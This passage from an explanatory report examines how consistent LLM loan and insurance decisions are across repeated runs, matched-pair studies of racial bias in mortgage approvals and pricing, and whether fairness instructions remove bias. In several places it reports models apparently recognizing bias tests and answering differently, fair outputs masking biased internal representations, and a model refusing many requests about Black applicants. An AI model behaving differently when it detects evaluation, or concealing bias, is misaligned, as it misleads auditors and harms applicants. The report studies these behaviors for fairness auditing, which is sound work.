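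Rearranging the workflow can have an even larger effect. Han ran the 32 cases through a single call to the small Llama model and through a chain of ten agents, each of which saw only part of the file or other agents' reports. At temperature zero, each arrangement gave the same decision every time it repeated a case, but the two arrangements agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Introducing a multi-step pipeline like the one that improved accuracy in the Brigham Young experiment may therefore change many of a firm's decisions, even if its underwriting rules stay the same.

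### Are larger models less consistent?

Khatchadourian and Franco recommended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for credit decisions and other regulated work, and called a 120-billion-parameter model "non-compliant". They tested five models on three tasks at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, running each combination 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. The tasks were answering questions about banks' annual reports using retrieval, writing a short client summary in a fixed format, and turning a question into a database query.

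At temperature zero, the shares of identical outputs were as follows.

| Model | Annual reports | Client summary | Database query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

These results do not show that size is the cause. The only model with 120 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B, differed from the others in more than size. For example, it is a reasoning model, which gives rounding differences more room to grow. Llama 3.3 70B, nearly ten times the size of the small models, matched them on two of the three tasks. Qwen also ran on a local machine, while the other four models ran on IBM's cloud.

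Sixteen runs are too few to establish that a model is fully consistent. If a model gave a different answer once in every 20 runs on average, it would still have a 44% chance of getting through 16 runs without one:

```
0.95^16 ≈ 0.44
```

The biggest problem for a lender is that the researchers compared the exact text, so two refusals with the same reason in slightly different words would count as inconsistent. None of the tasks was a credit decision. The results are useful for a firm that needs identical wording, for example in a regulatory report, but they give little reason to reject a large model for underwriting.

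Later work compared decisions instead of text. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested models on invented money-laundering alerts and data errors, with three possible actions for each. GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller relative of the 120B model, made the same decision in all eight runs on 86% of the alerts and 84% of the data errors. Qwen2.5 7B did so on 100% and 94%. Both ran locally at temperature zero. So small models can vary too, and the inconsistency of the GPT-OSS models may have more to do with their design than their size.

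The paper also explains why such figures depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all agree, but only a 43% chance that eight will. A vendor can make the same model look much more consistent by testing it fewer times.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, tested two newer models on 100 similar cases, three times each. On average, 95.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's gave the most common decision for the case. With three runs, one differing decision lowers a case's score to 67%, so an average of 95.1% could mean that nearly 15% of cases got inconsistent decisions. Khatchadourian also warns that an older set of 4,157 replays can't be used to rank model designs, because the tasks, settings and providers differed. The same caution applies to the 2025 conclusion about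 size.

The closest example to checking an application against an underwriting manual comes from medical devices. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether a glucose meter's documents met a written requirement for at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, the model concluded once that the documents met the requirement, once that they did not, and three times that it could not tell. The two conflicting answers relied on different studies in the same document. A model reading a loan file could likewise base one decision on last month's payslip and the next on the annual summary.

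### Decision models

Decision models don't write text, so small differences don't grow over a long string of words. In tests in autumn 2026, their decisions were quite consistent, but not perfectly so.

Subramanian sent 50 requests twice to each of five decision models. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth, d1-ultra, did so in 96% of the pairs that could be compared. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), Jev 1.13 kept its first choice in 96.8% to 100% of identical repeats. Rao and Callison-Burch had Jev mark students' chemistry answers against a checklist five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once.

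No decision changed in the fifty pairs, which is encouraging, but a model that changed 5% of its decisions would have about an 8% chance of the same result. None of these tests involved loan or insurance applications, and the requests were probably shorter and tidier than real application files.

The probabilities were less steady than the choices. In Subramanian's test, they moved by up to 0.11 between runs, although one model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, returned identical probabilities each time. This variation matters if a lender sets its own cutoff, such as approving automatically at 0.80 or above and referring anything lower. The lender would approve a file that got 0.83 on one run but refer it if it got 0.78 on the next, even though the model's first choice was "approve" both times.

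Rao and Callison-Burch also found that whenever Jev's verdict changed, the average probability was within 0.1 of 50%. By comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small language model with its temperature fixed at 1.0, repeated 71 of 82 judgments (87%). Many of its judgments involved choosing a level on a scale, which leaves more ways to differ than a yes or no.

### What this means for a borderline applicant

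The chance of getting the same result again can vary between applicants even when it averages 97%. Most may be almost certain to get the same result, while a few have a chance close to 50%.

If a model approves a particular application with probability p, two independent runs disagree when one approves and the other refuses:

```
chance of disagreement = 2 × p × (1 - p)
```

At p = 0.6, that gives 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A firm might try to fix this by running the model five times and taking the majority. The chance of at least three approvals is

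```
10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683
```

and two such votes disagree with probability 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or about 43%. The vote helps much more when the model already leans strongly one way.

| Approved in | Two single runs disagree | Two majority votes of five disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of runs | 48% | 43% |
| 80% of runs | 32% | 11% |
| 95% of runs | 9.5% | 0.2% |

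If the model approves an application in 60% of runs, reducing the chance that two decisions disagree to 5% would take a vote of roughly 90 runs for each decision. Voting also makes the model's more frequent answer more likely to be the final decision, whether or not that answer is right. If this application should have been refused, a vote of five runs raises the chance of wrongly approving it from 60% to 68%.

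Inconsistent decisions also favor applicants who reapply. An applicant with a 60% chance of approval on each attempt has an 84% chance of being approved within two attempts and about 94% within three. A broker who knows this can resubmit the same file, while an applicant who accepts the first refusal goes without the loan. Similar variation in insurance premiums would conflict with the principle of equal prices for equal risks.

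The firm may not notice any of this from its approval rate. Imagine 1,000 applications, of which the model always approves 500, always refuses 300, and approves each of the remaining 200 in 60% of runs. It will approve about 620 each time, and in 95% of runs the total will be between about 606 and 634. A monthly report would show a steady 61% to 63%. Yet between any two runs, about 96 applicants would get a different decision, because

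```
200 × 0.48 = 96
```

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose which research papers to keep for a literature review. It kept 493 of 1,131 papers in the first run and 509 in the second, but it changed its decision on 94 papers, dropping 39 and adding 55. A firm has to compare decisions case by case to find changes like these.

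A low flip rate on repeated runs does not show that the decisions are good. Han gave 32 real home-equity applications to the small Llama model at temperature zero. The model produced identical output for each application in all five runs and approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the earlier scoring model had refused.

### Which remedy addresses which cause

Each cause needs its own remedy, and fixing one leaves the others in place.

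| Cause | Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Set the temperature to zero | Some hosted models do not allow it |
| Rounding that depends on server load | Use software that adds in a fixed order | The firm must control the server or find a provider that offers this |
| Model updates | Request a dated version, and test any new one on past applications before switching | The provider may withdraw the old version |
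| Wording and layout | Have code build every prompt from one approved template | Applicants' own documents still vary |

The second remedy has become easier to get. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built fixed-order addition into SGLang, a free program for running open models. Fixed-order addition makes processing somewhat slower. In the Thinking Machines Lab's early version, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. A lender that reads a few thousand files a day could probably accept the delay, though it would have to use an open model.

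Fixing the order of addition makes identical files get identical answers, but in a close case, a different layout or one extra line in a bank statement could still change the decision. Storing each answer and returning it when the same file comes in again has the same weakness, since any small change makes it a new file.

For close cases, repeated runs are more useful as a warning than as a vote. Suppose the firm runs the model five times with some randomness and sends the file to an underwriter unless all five agree. An application with a 60% chance of approval would go to the underwriter 91% of the time:

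```
1 - 0.6⁵ - 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.91
```

An application with a 95% chance of one decision would go to human review 23% of the time. The firm pays for five runs and some unnecessary reviews, but most of the applications that could easily go either way reach a person. This only works if the runs can differ. At temperature zero on a fixed-order server, all five would always agree, so the check would flag nothing. A firm with that setup could vary the wording or layout instead. None of these methods catches an error that the model makes every time.

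The hybrid design described earlier removes part of the problem, because the decision can change only if the extracted facts change. For example, one run might extract savings of $9,000 and another $14,000.

### Are people more consistent?

Underwriters also disagree with one another, and the same underwriter may judge a file differently on another day. A lender therefore needs to know whether a model is more or less consistent than the people it would replace. Experiments comparing the two in other fields have had mixed results.

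*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model identify the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice. The two runs agreed with an F1 score of 78.3%, compared with 88.1% for two human experts. The gap was wider for the legal sources that the judgments cited (73.2% against 97.1%), partly because the model invented different references in each run.

Results from Rao and Callison-Burch suggest the opposite. On sets of essays, conversations and written answers, individual human raters matched the rounded average of the other raters in 51% to 73% of their ratings. GPT-5.6 Luna's 87% agreement with itself came from much the same material. But this comparison favors the model because it sets one model's repeated answers against the opinions of different people.

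Neither experiment involved underwriters. A fair test would give the same loan or insurance files to several underwriters and to several runs of a model. It would also give each underwriter some files twice, weeks apart. The result would help show how much a lender gains from referring borderline files to a person, since referral replaces the model's inconsistency with that person's.

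## Do prompted models treat otherwise identical applicants differently?

Some do. In 2024, leading models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for mortgage applicants described as Black than for otherwise identical applicants described as white. A 2026 test of newer models, in which only applicants' names signaled race, found no reliable difference. Another 2026 test found large differences among small open models when prompts included the racial make-up of the applicant's neighborhood. The experiments signaled race in different ways and required different answers, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

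### How a matched-pair test works

A lender's approval rates alone can't show whether a model reacts to race, because groups also differ in average income, debt and credit history. A matched-pair test holds these factors fixed. The researcher copies an application, changes only the signal of race, sex or age, and compares the two decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that labor economists first used the method on employers, who called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with the same résumés and Black-sounding names.

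Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs. In 20 it approves the white applicant and refuses the Black one, and in 10 it does the reverse.

```
gap in approval rates          = (20 - 10) / 1,000 = 1 percentage point
flip rate for a change of race = (20 + 10) / 1,000 = 3%
```

The gap shows which group does worse, while the flip rate shows only how many decisions changed. Some of those changes may be random, since models can give different answers to the same prompt. In a large test, random changes roughly cancel out when the gap is calculated. A test that large would need more pairs than most experiments use: about 2,350 for an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point gap in this example.

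### When the application states the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, applied the method to mortgages. The figures here come from their August 2025 version. They sampled 1,000 real applications from the records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public records omit credit scores, so they tested each application with invented scores of 640, 715 and 790. They paired each score with each of two races, which made six prompts per application and 6,000 in total.

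The prompt listed the loan amount, property value, income, debts, state and race, among other facts. The model had to return a 1 or 0 for approval and an interest rate between 3% and 10%. The prompt included no lender's rule, so the model had to use its own criteria for judging a mortgage. The main model was GPT-4 Turbo at temperature zero.

To measure the gap, they estimated a regression:

```
approval = a × credit score + b × Black + loan effect + error
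```

"Black" is 1 for copies labeled Black and 0 for copies labeled white. The loan effect gives each of the 1,000 applications its own starting level, so the regression compares copies of the same application only with each other. The coefficient b is the average difference in approval between Black and white applicants with the same file. Because every application appears with every combination of race and score, b equals the difference between the two approval rates. The regression also gives a margin of error, and an extra term can show whether the gap depends on credit score. A second regression replaces approval with the interest rate.

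GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for about 96% of white applicants and 87% of otherwise identical Black applicants. The estimated gap was 8.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point. The model also gave Black applicants interest rates that were 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher on average.

Weaker applications had wider gaps. The coefficients imply these differences at the three credit scores:

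| Credit score | Approval rate lower for Black applicants by | Interest rate higher by |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 14.4 points | 49 basis points |
| 715 | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| 790 | 2.6 points | 21 basis points |

Heavy debts and a small down payment widened the gaps too. Bowen and colleagues calculated that on a $334,000 loan, a Black borrower with a credit score of 654 would pay 5.88% interest, while a white borrower with the same score would pay 5.41%. The difference is about $99 a month, or $35,700 over 30 years.

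The experiment was repeated with the same model in July 2024, three months after the first run. The approval gap had grown to 13.5 points and the interest rate gap to 44 basis points. Both gaps were in the same direction as before, but a lender that had tested only in April would have badly underestimated their size by July.

### Why one paper gives both 120 and 52 credit-score points

To put the approval gap in familiar terms, Bowen and colleagues converted it into credit-score points. For GPT-4 Turbo, a rise of one standard deviation in credit score (61 points) increased approval by 4.3 percentage points. The gap of 8.5 points is about twice that:

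```
0.085 / 0.043 × 61 ≈ 120
```

For GPT-4 Turbo, the label "Black" hurt an applicant on this measure as much as a credit score 120 points lower. That was the largest effect among the models tested; the 52 points given in the paper's introduction is the average across them.

Both numbers need care. The conversion divides by the effect of the credit score, which was small because GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly everyone, and a small divisor produces a large result. The 4.3 points are also an average of two very different effects: 1.9 points for white applicants and 6.7 for Black applicants. With the white figure alone, the answer would be

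```
0.085 / 0.019 × 61 ≈ 273
```

which is far beyond the 150-point range of scores in the experiment. The same conversion for interest rates is much steadier, at 31 points with the average effect and 34 with the white one. The 8.5 percentage points and 35 basis points are safer to quote than any credit-score equivalent of the approval gap.

### Other models of the same generation

Bowen and colleagues sent the same prompts to seven more models available in April 2024.

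| Model | Approval rate lower for Black applicants by | Interest rate higher by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 31.9 points | 47.3 basis points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 8.3 points | 36.5 basis points |
| GPT-4 (2023) | No significant gap | 9.3 basis points |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 8.5 points | 35.2 basis points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.1 points | 19.3 basis points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 points | 23.8 basis points |
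| Llama 3 8B | Approved everyone | 6.7 basis points |
| Llama 3 70B | No significant gap | 23.7 basis points |

All eight models recommended higher rates for Black applicants, but only five had a significant approval gap. Llama 3 70B approved about 99% of both groups but recommended rates nearly a quarter of a percentage point higher for Black applicants, a difference that an audit of approvals alone would have missed.

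More capable models did not reliably treat applicants more equally. Claude 3 Opus had a wider approval gap than the smaller Sonnet, and GPT-4 Turbo had a wider one than the older GPT-4. Opus also gave a usable answer to only 74% of the requests about Black applicants, compared with nearly all of those about white applicants. When the response format allowed an explanation, it often declined on the ground that race should not affect lending. That objection is reasonable, but in a working system these refusals could make Black applicants wait for a manual review while white applicants get an immediate answer.

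### Other groups, and weaker signals of race

A further experiment with GPT-4 Turbo included applications that did not mention race, which made it possible to see what each label did.

| Label, compared with no label | Approval rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7 points lower | 30 basis points higher |
| Hispanic | 1.2 points lower | 12 basis points higher |
| Asian | No significant difference | 6 basis points lower |
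| White | 0.8 points higher | 5 basis points lower |

The model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them rates 17 basis points higher. It charged 50-year-olds 4 basis points more than 30-year-olds, but the difference in approvals was not significant. Men and women got practically the same results.

Lenders have little reason to type an applicant's race into a prompt, but names and addresses are in almost every file. Bowen and colleagues therefore replaced the race line with a name that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 10 basis points, but both were still statistically significant.

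In another version, the prompt instead named the city with either the highest or the lowest share of Black residents in the state. Rates were 6 basis points higher for the city with the higher share, but approvals did not differ significantly. City is a weak signal of race, since in twelve states the two cities' Black shares differed by less than five percentage points.

A further test used 1,000 approved loans with actual credit scores and repayment records to check whether race might have given the model real information about risk. Without race in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo recommended rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, but adjusting for credit score, debts and down payment removed nearly all of that gap. With the borrower's true race in the prompt, a gap of 43 basis points remained after the same adjustment. Black and white borrowers with similar finances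 did not differ significantly in how often they fell behind on payments.

This makes it unlikely that the model was pricing risk accurately, but the repayment comparison is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a late-payment rate about 11 percentage points lower among Black borrowers to one 6 points higher.

### Newer models that saw only names

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five much newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, consumer credit files and emergency patients. Each area had 12 base profiles, and each profile appeared under 40 full names, five for each sex in each of four racial groups. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applications side by side.

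The researchers planned 36 comparisons before collecting the data. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's, for each combination of three areas and three types of answer. Even if names made no difference, about two of these comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence, and none of the 36 differences met that stricter standard.

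In lending, the result that came closest to passing the correction for multiple comparisons, but didn't, was a difference in ratings that favored Black applicants. Their files scored 0.045 points higher on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value of about 0.002 would be significant for a single test, but to pass the correction as the only finding among 36, it would have needed to be below 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014.

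A null result means little unless the test could have detected an effect. The smallest difference that Vohra and Ravikiran had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.042 points for loan ratings, which is very small, and 0.132 positions out of four for loan rankings, a weaker test. They report the equivalent figure for yes-or-no hiring decisions, 0.47 percentage points, but not for loan approvals, the outcome a lender would care about most.

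They also planted biases in the rankings of emergency patients to test whether their method would find them. It measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

An application's place in the list had at least as much influence as the name on it. The first application in a group of four gained 0.11 positions on average. In standardized units, this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of any demographic group, although the data can't establish that the order effect is really larger. Lenders avoid this problem if they judge files one at a time. If they ask a model to rank a batch, for example to decide which applications an underwriter sees first, they should shuffle the order.

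In some of the rankings, the models compared four copies of one application with names from four racial groups, and they ranked all four equally every time. When Vohra and Ravikiran then asked the models in an open question what the request had been for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models also gave equal ranks to copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and described those requests as bias tests just as often. They may have ranked the copies equally because they recognized a test, but equal rank is also the right answer for otherwise identical files, so such an obvious test shows almost nothing about how a model treats applicants in ordinary work.

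For this reason, the main ranking results come from groups of four applications of different quality, with the names rotated so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level. Only 2% of the open answers identified these as bias tests.

### Names, credentials and wording

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had eleven models judge short invented cases in ten fields, including loan approvals and insurance claims. To compare the effect of names with that of other details that should not matter, they changed names (for example, from "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington"), swapped a prestigious source for a modest one, or restated a fact in negative terms ("5% died" instead of "95% survived").

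These are the flip rates for each kind of change, with 95% intervals:

| Change | Loan approval | Insurance claim approval |
|---|---|---|
| Name or other demographic detail | 0.0% (0.0 to 3.4) | 4.5% (2.0 to 10.2) |
| Credentials or prestige | 3.6% (1.4 to 9.0) | 5.5% (2.5 to 11.5) |
| Positive or negative wording | 3.7% (1.4 to 9.1) | 5.6% (2.6 to 11.7) |

Each figure comes from about 110 pairs, ten per model, so 4.5% means five changed decisions. About 5% of decisions also changed in control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and none of the six results is clearly above that level. Across all ten fields, credentials (5.8%) and wording (5.0%) changed more decisions than names did (2.2%), but investment advice accounted for much of that difference. In that field, credentials and wording each changed more than 20% of decisions.

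The zero for loans is reassuring only about large effects. If changing a name truly altered 1.3% of loan decisions, the smallest share that could produce the name gap in GPT-4 Turbo's approvals, the chance of seeing no changes in 110 pairs would still be

```
0.987^110 ≈ 0.24
```

The invented cases may also be too simple. Basu and Chakraborty built 200 pairs from the records of real criminal defendants, and GPT-5.2 changed its sentencing recommendation in 7.5% of them when the name or race changed. The rate for the invented criminal cases, averaged over all 11 models, was 3.7%. Part of the difference may come from testing a different set of models, but real files also contain more details that could affect a model's recommendation.

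Basu and Chakraborty also tried a version of the hybrid design described earlier, in which the model extracts facts and code applies the rule. For a loan, the model reduced the file to a few labels, such as "good", "fair" or "poor" credit, and code approved anyone whose labels earned enough points. Across all fields and all three kinds of change, flip rates fell for seven of nine models. Kimi K2.5's rate fell from 5.5% to zero, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, which they attribute to inconsistent extraction. Choosing a label such as "fair credit" requires judgment, so an applicant's name can still influence the result before the code runs.

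There is much less evidence on insurance. The insurance cases here concerned claims, not whether to accept an applicant or what to charge. However, *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) reports that adding a race field changed predicted prices.

### Neighborhoods

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found much larger differences than either of the other 2026 tests. They created 8,373 pairs by taking real mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and making a copy of each, set in a mostly white area of the same metropolitan region with a similar average income. The prompt included the percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race.

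Averaged over five states and three groups, the refusal rate for the minority area was higher by

- 12.0 points with Llama 3.1 8B;
- 8.8 points with a version of that model trained further on financial text;
- 4.1 points with Qwen2.5 7B;
- 0.6 points with Mistral 7B.

The widest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the same applications when the area was mostly white.

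Models could treat applicants differently even when refusal rates were nearly equal. Mistral refused the two versions almost equally often, but among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic areas and 2.56 for white ones. The finance model cited credit history more often for Black areas in Georgia (52.6% against 45.9%), although the prompt contained no credit history.

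Several features of the test probably enlarged the gaps. The prompt had no credit score, savings or employment record, so the neighborhood had more influence than it would in a full file. Real lenders had refused every application, so the sample was full of weak cases. The area's average income also changed slightly between the two copies, because the match allowed a difference of up to 10%. The models are small and old, although the study is recent, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that lenders are more likely to use larger ones.

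### Decision models need a different test

A decision model can give two otherwise identical applicants the same choice but different probabilities, and comparing only the choices would miss the difference. If the lender sets its own cutoff, like the 0.80 in the earlier example, a change of name could send one applicant to an underwriter while the other gets automatic approval.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, propose a protocol that would catch this. The tester

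1. runs each case again with the options in a different order;
2. repeats runs without any change, to measure random variation;
3. compares the probabilities as well as the chosen answers.

They applied it to 12 models, including several ordinary language models for comparison, and collected 1,638,000 decisions. The questions came from general tests of social bias and did not involve loans or insurance. Many asked, for example, which of two people had done something wrong, but gave too little information to tell, so the correct answer was that nobody could know.

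Jev answered "can't tell" 99.5% of the time, so its choices looked almost free of bias, but the probabilities it gave to the other options leaned toward stereotypes in all 11 categories of question. Asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave a probability of 0.64 to "can't tell", 0.36 to the judge and nothing to the cook. In lending, the option to "refer" an application could hide bias in the same way. A model might seem fair because it refers doubtful cases from every group, and the difference in how it treats those groups would appear only when the lender removed that option or set its own cutoff.

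Reordering the options changed 0.1% to 2.1% of Jev's choices, depending on the category, but 22% to 33% of the choices made by Laya, an open decision model. A tester who skips the first step of the protocol could mistake that instability for bias or miss a bias that it hides. Sending low-confidence cases to a person would not necessarily help, because with the two Clef models from Cloudflare, stereotyped answers were generally more common among the confident decisions, which a lender would let through without review.

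In the one existing pricing test, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 25,000 responses from Jev on what to charge a customer. They first changed the customer's name, then stated ethnicity and sex outright, and found only small differences between groups.

### What could explain the different results

The gap a test finds between racial groups depends a good deal on how the prompt signals race. Bowen and colleagues tested the same model on the same 1,000 loans with a stated race and with a name, and the approval gap was about 85% smaller when the prompt gave only a name. Tests that rely on names are therefore likely to find a small effect, even in a model that reacts strongly to race. Other signals may produce different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an experiment with 14.8 million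 prompts, reported in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), in which the size and even the direction of bias depended on the signal.

Names alone do not seem to explain the whole contrast. A Black name changed GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates by about 0.09 standardized units and its approvals by about 0.045. Vohra and Ravikiran could detect differences in loan ratings as small as about 0.04, so they would probably have seen a similar penalty if their five models had applied one. Instead, the ratings slightly favored Black names. The scales are not strictly comparable, however.

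The most obvious explanation for the different results in lending is that some studies tested newer models. In hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, while later models favored Black applicants. That supports the idea that bias changes between generations, though favoring Black applicants is also unequal treatment. The lending studies also differed in other ways, including their prompts, applications and questions, so their data can't isolate the effect of model age. The missing experiment is to send Bowen and colleagues' prompts, with stated race and with names, to current models.

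The measured gap also depends on the type of answer requested. In Bowen and colleagues' data, Llama 3 70B and the older GPT-4 had no significant approval gap but quoted Black applicants higher interest rates, because a small bias can change a price without turning an approval into a denial. Vohra and Ravikiran did not ask for prices. Their ratings are the closest substitute, but they are weak evidence of whether current models would quote equal interest rates.

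Twelve credit files is also a very small sample. If most of them are clear approvals or clear denials for a model, changing the name won't change the decision, however many names the researcher tries. Vohra and Ravikiran checked that no single profile drove their main results, but that check doesn't cover kinds of applicant missing from the 12. In the 2024 data, the approval gap was more than five times as wide at a credit score of 640 as at 790, so a test with few borderline files could miss most of the gap.

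Of the possible explanations for equal ratings, the hardest to assess is that the models recognized a bias test. When the models had rated a single application, none of their open answers identified a bias test, which suggests that recognition did not produce the equal ratings. But when the question offered "a test of fairness" as one of five possible answers, the share of single applications that models put in that category ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true figure could be anywhere between. Recognition also does not guarantee equal treatment. GPT-4 Turbo reacted far more to a line reading "Race: Black" than to a name, even though such a line is one of the plainest signs of a bias test. A model may also give equal answers while having racial associations internally, which *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examines. The same doubt applies when a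 model is instructed to use no bias.

None of these lending tests gave the model a lender's written rule to apply. A firm rule, such as a limit of 43% on debt payments, should leave less room for race to matter, but race could still affect how the model interprets terms the rule doesn't define. In the invented case from the first section, the decision depended on whether a parent's gift of $5,000 counted as savings. A model that counted the gift for one name and not for another would discriminate while appearing to follow the rule. To check for this, a lender would have to run matched pairs, including many borderline files, through its own prompt and compare the savings figures as well as the decisions.

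## Can an instruction to be fair remove bias, or does it only hide it?

An instruction to be fair can close a measured gap in decisions between racial groups, but the same wording may do little for another model or even widen its gap. Some models give equal decisions but still represent race internally, and that representation can change a decision if someone alters the model or the prompt. When a matched-pair test reveals a gap, adding a sentence to the prompt is the easiest thing a lender can try.

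### The "use no bias" experiment

Bowen and colleagues repeated their mortgage experiment on GPT-4 Turbo, adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before both the approval question and the interest rate question. They kept the loans, the credit scores and the line stating the applicant's race the same.

The approval gap of 8.5 percentage points disappeared at every credit score. The interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points, which was still statistically significant. It remained wider at lower credit scores, at about 18 basis points for a score of 640 and 10 for 790. On the $334,000 loan in the earlier example, 14 basis points cost a borrower nearly $30 a month.

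A second wording, "Make sure you comply with the Fair Lending Act and ECOA", worked less well, leaving an approval gap of 2.4 points and an interest rate gap of 25 basis points. (ECOA is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US statute on credit discrimination.) This wording also made loans more expensive for both groups, which the gaps alone don't show. The table combines several of the paper's experiments to show how each prompt changed the average rate compared with the original prompt without a race line.

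| Instruction | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 basis points lower | 30 higher | 35 |
| Use no bias | 16 lower | 2 lower | 14 |
| Comply with the law | 13 higher | 38 higher | 25 |

When the prompt said "use no bias", Black applicants paid almost exactly what they would have paid if it had mentioned neither race nor bias. A gap remained because white applicants paid less than that baseline. The instruction might lower rates for everyone, but nobody tested it on applications that didn't state the applicant's race, so its separate effect is unknown.

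The experiment shows that wording can change a model's recommendations a great deal. But Bowen and colleagues tried the instruction on only one of the eight models in their study, a model from early 2024, and they did not try it when a name or city signaled race. A model can easily connect an instruction about bias with a line reading "Race: Black", but it may not connect the instruction as easily with a surname on a payslip.

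### Other models and other wordings

In the neighborhood experiment described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues tested three instructions on four small open models. One told the model to comply with ECOA and not to discriminate. Another said that the neighborhood's demographics must not influence the decision, and the last gave the model the role of a fair lending examiner. These are the average gaps in refusal rates between minority and mostly white areas, in percentage points:

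| Model | No instruction | Comply with ECOA | Ignore the neighborhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Finance version of Llama | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Naming the exact factor to ignore worked best for three of the four models, but it halved the gap for only one of the three models that had a sizable gap. The examiner role widened the gap for three models. The researchers used a chat format that Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen were not trained on. This can weaken the influence of the opening instructions, so the results may understate what instructions can do.

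The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusal. Without an instruction, the models cited "Other" significantly more often for the minority area in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and racial group. With the ECOA instruction, that rose to 35. Qwen gave more reasons for minority areas without the instruction, but with it gave fewer and used "Other" instead. An auditor who counted reasons might mistake this for an improvement, although an applicant can't learn from "Other" what to fix.

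Research on hiring suggests that an anti-bias instruction can also work in a simple test and fail in realistic use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. With short prompts, the models showed little bias. When the prompts included a company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favor of Black and female candidates, despite the instructions. A lender's prompt, with a long manual and many documents, is more like these detailed prompts than the short ones.

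*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several published prompting methods, and *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two instructions in hiring. Neither paper found a method or instruction that worked consistently.

### Equal approvals with unequal margins

An instruction could equalize decisions without equalizing how close each applicant comes to refusal. When a model must answer "approve" or "refuse", it calculates a score for each word. The margin is the difference:

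```
margin = score for "approve" - score for "refuse"
probability of "approve" = 1 / (1 + e^(-margin))
```

If the software always picks the more likely word, a positive margin means approval. Suppose a model judges three invented applications twice each, once with a white name and once with a Black name, and the margin is always 0.8 lower with the Black name.

| Application | Margin, white name | Margin, Black name | Decisions |
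|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.4 (92% approve) | 1.6 (83%) | Both approved |
| Middling | 1.2 (77%) | 0.4 (60%) | Both approved |
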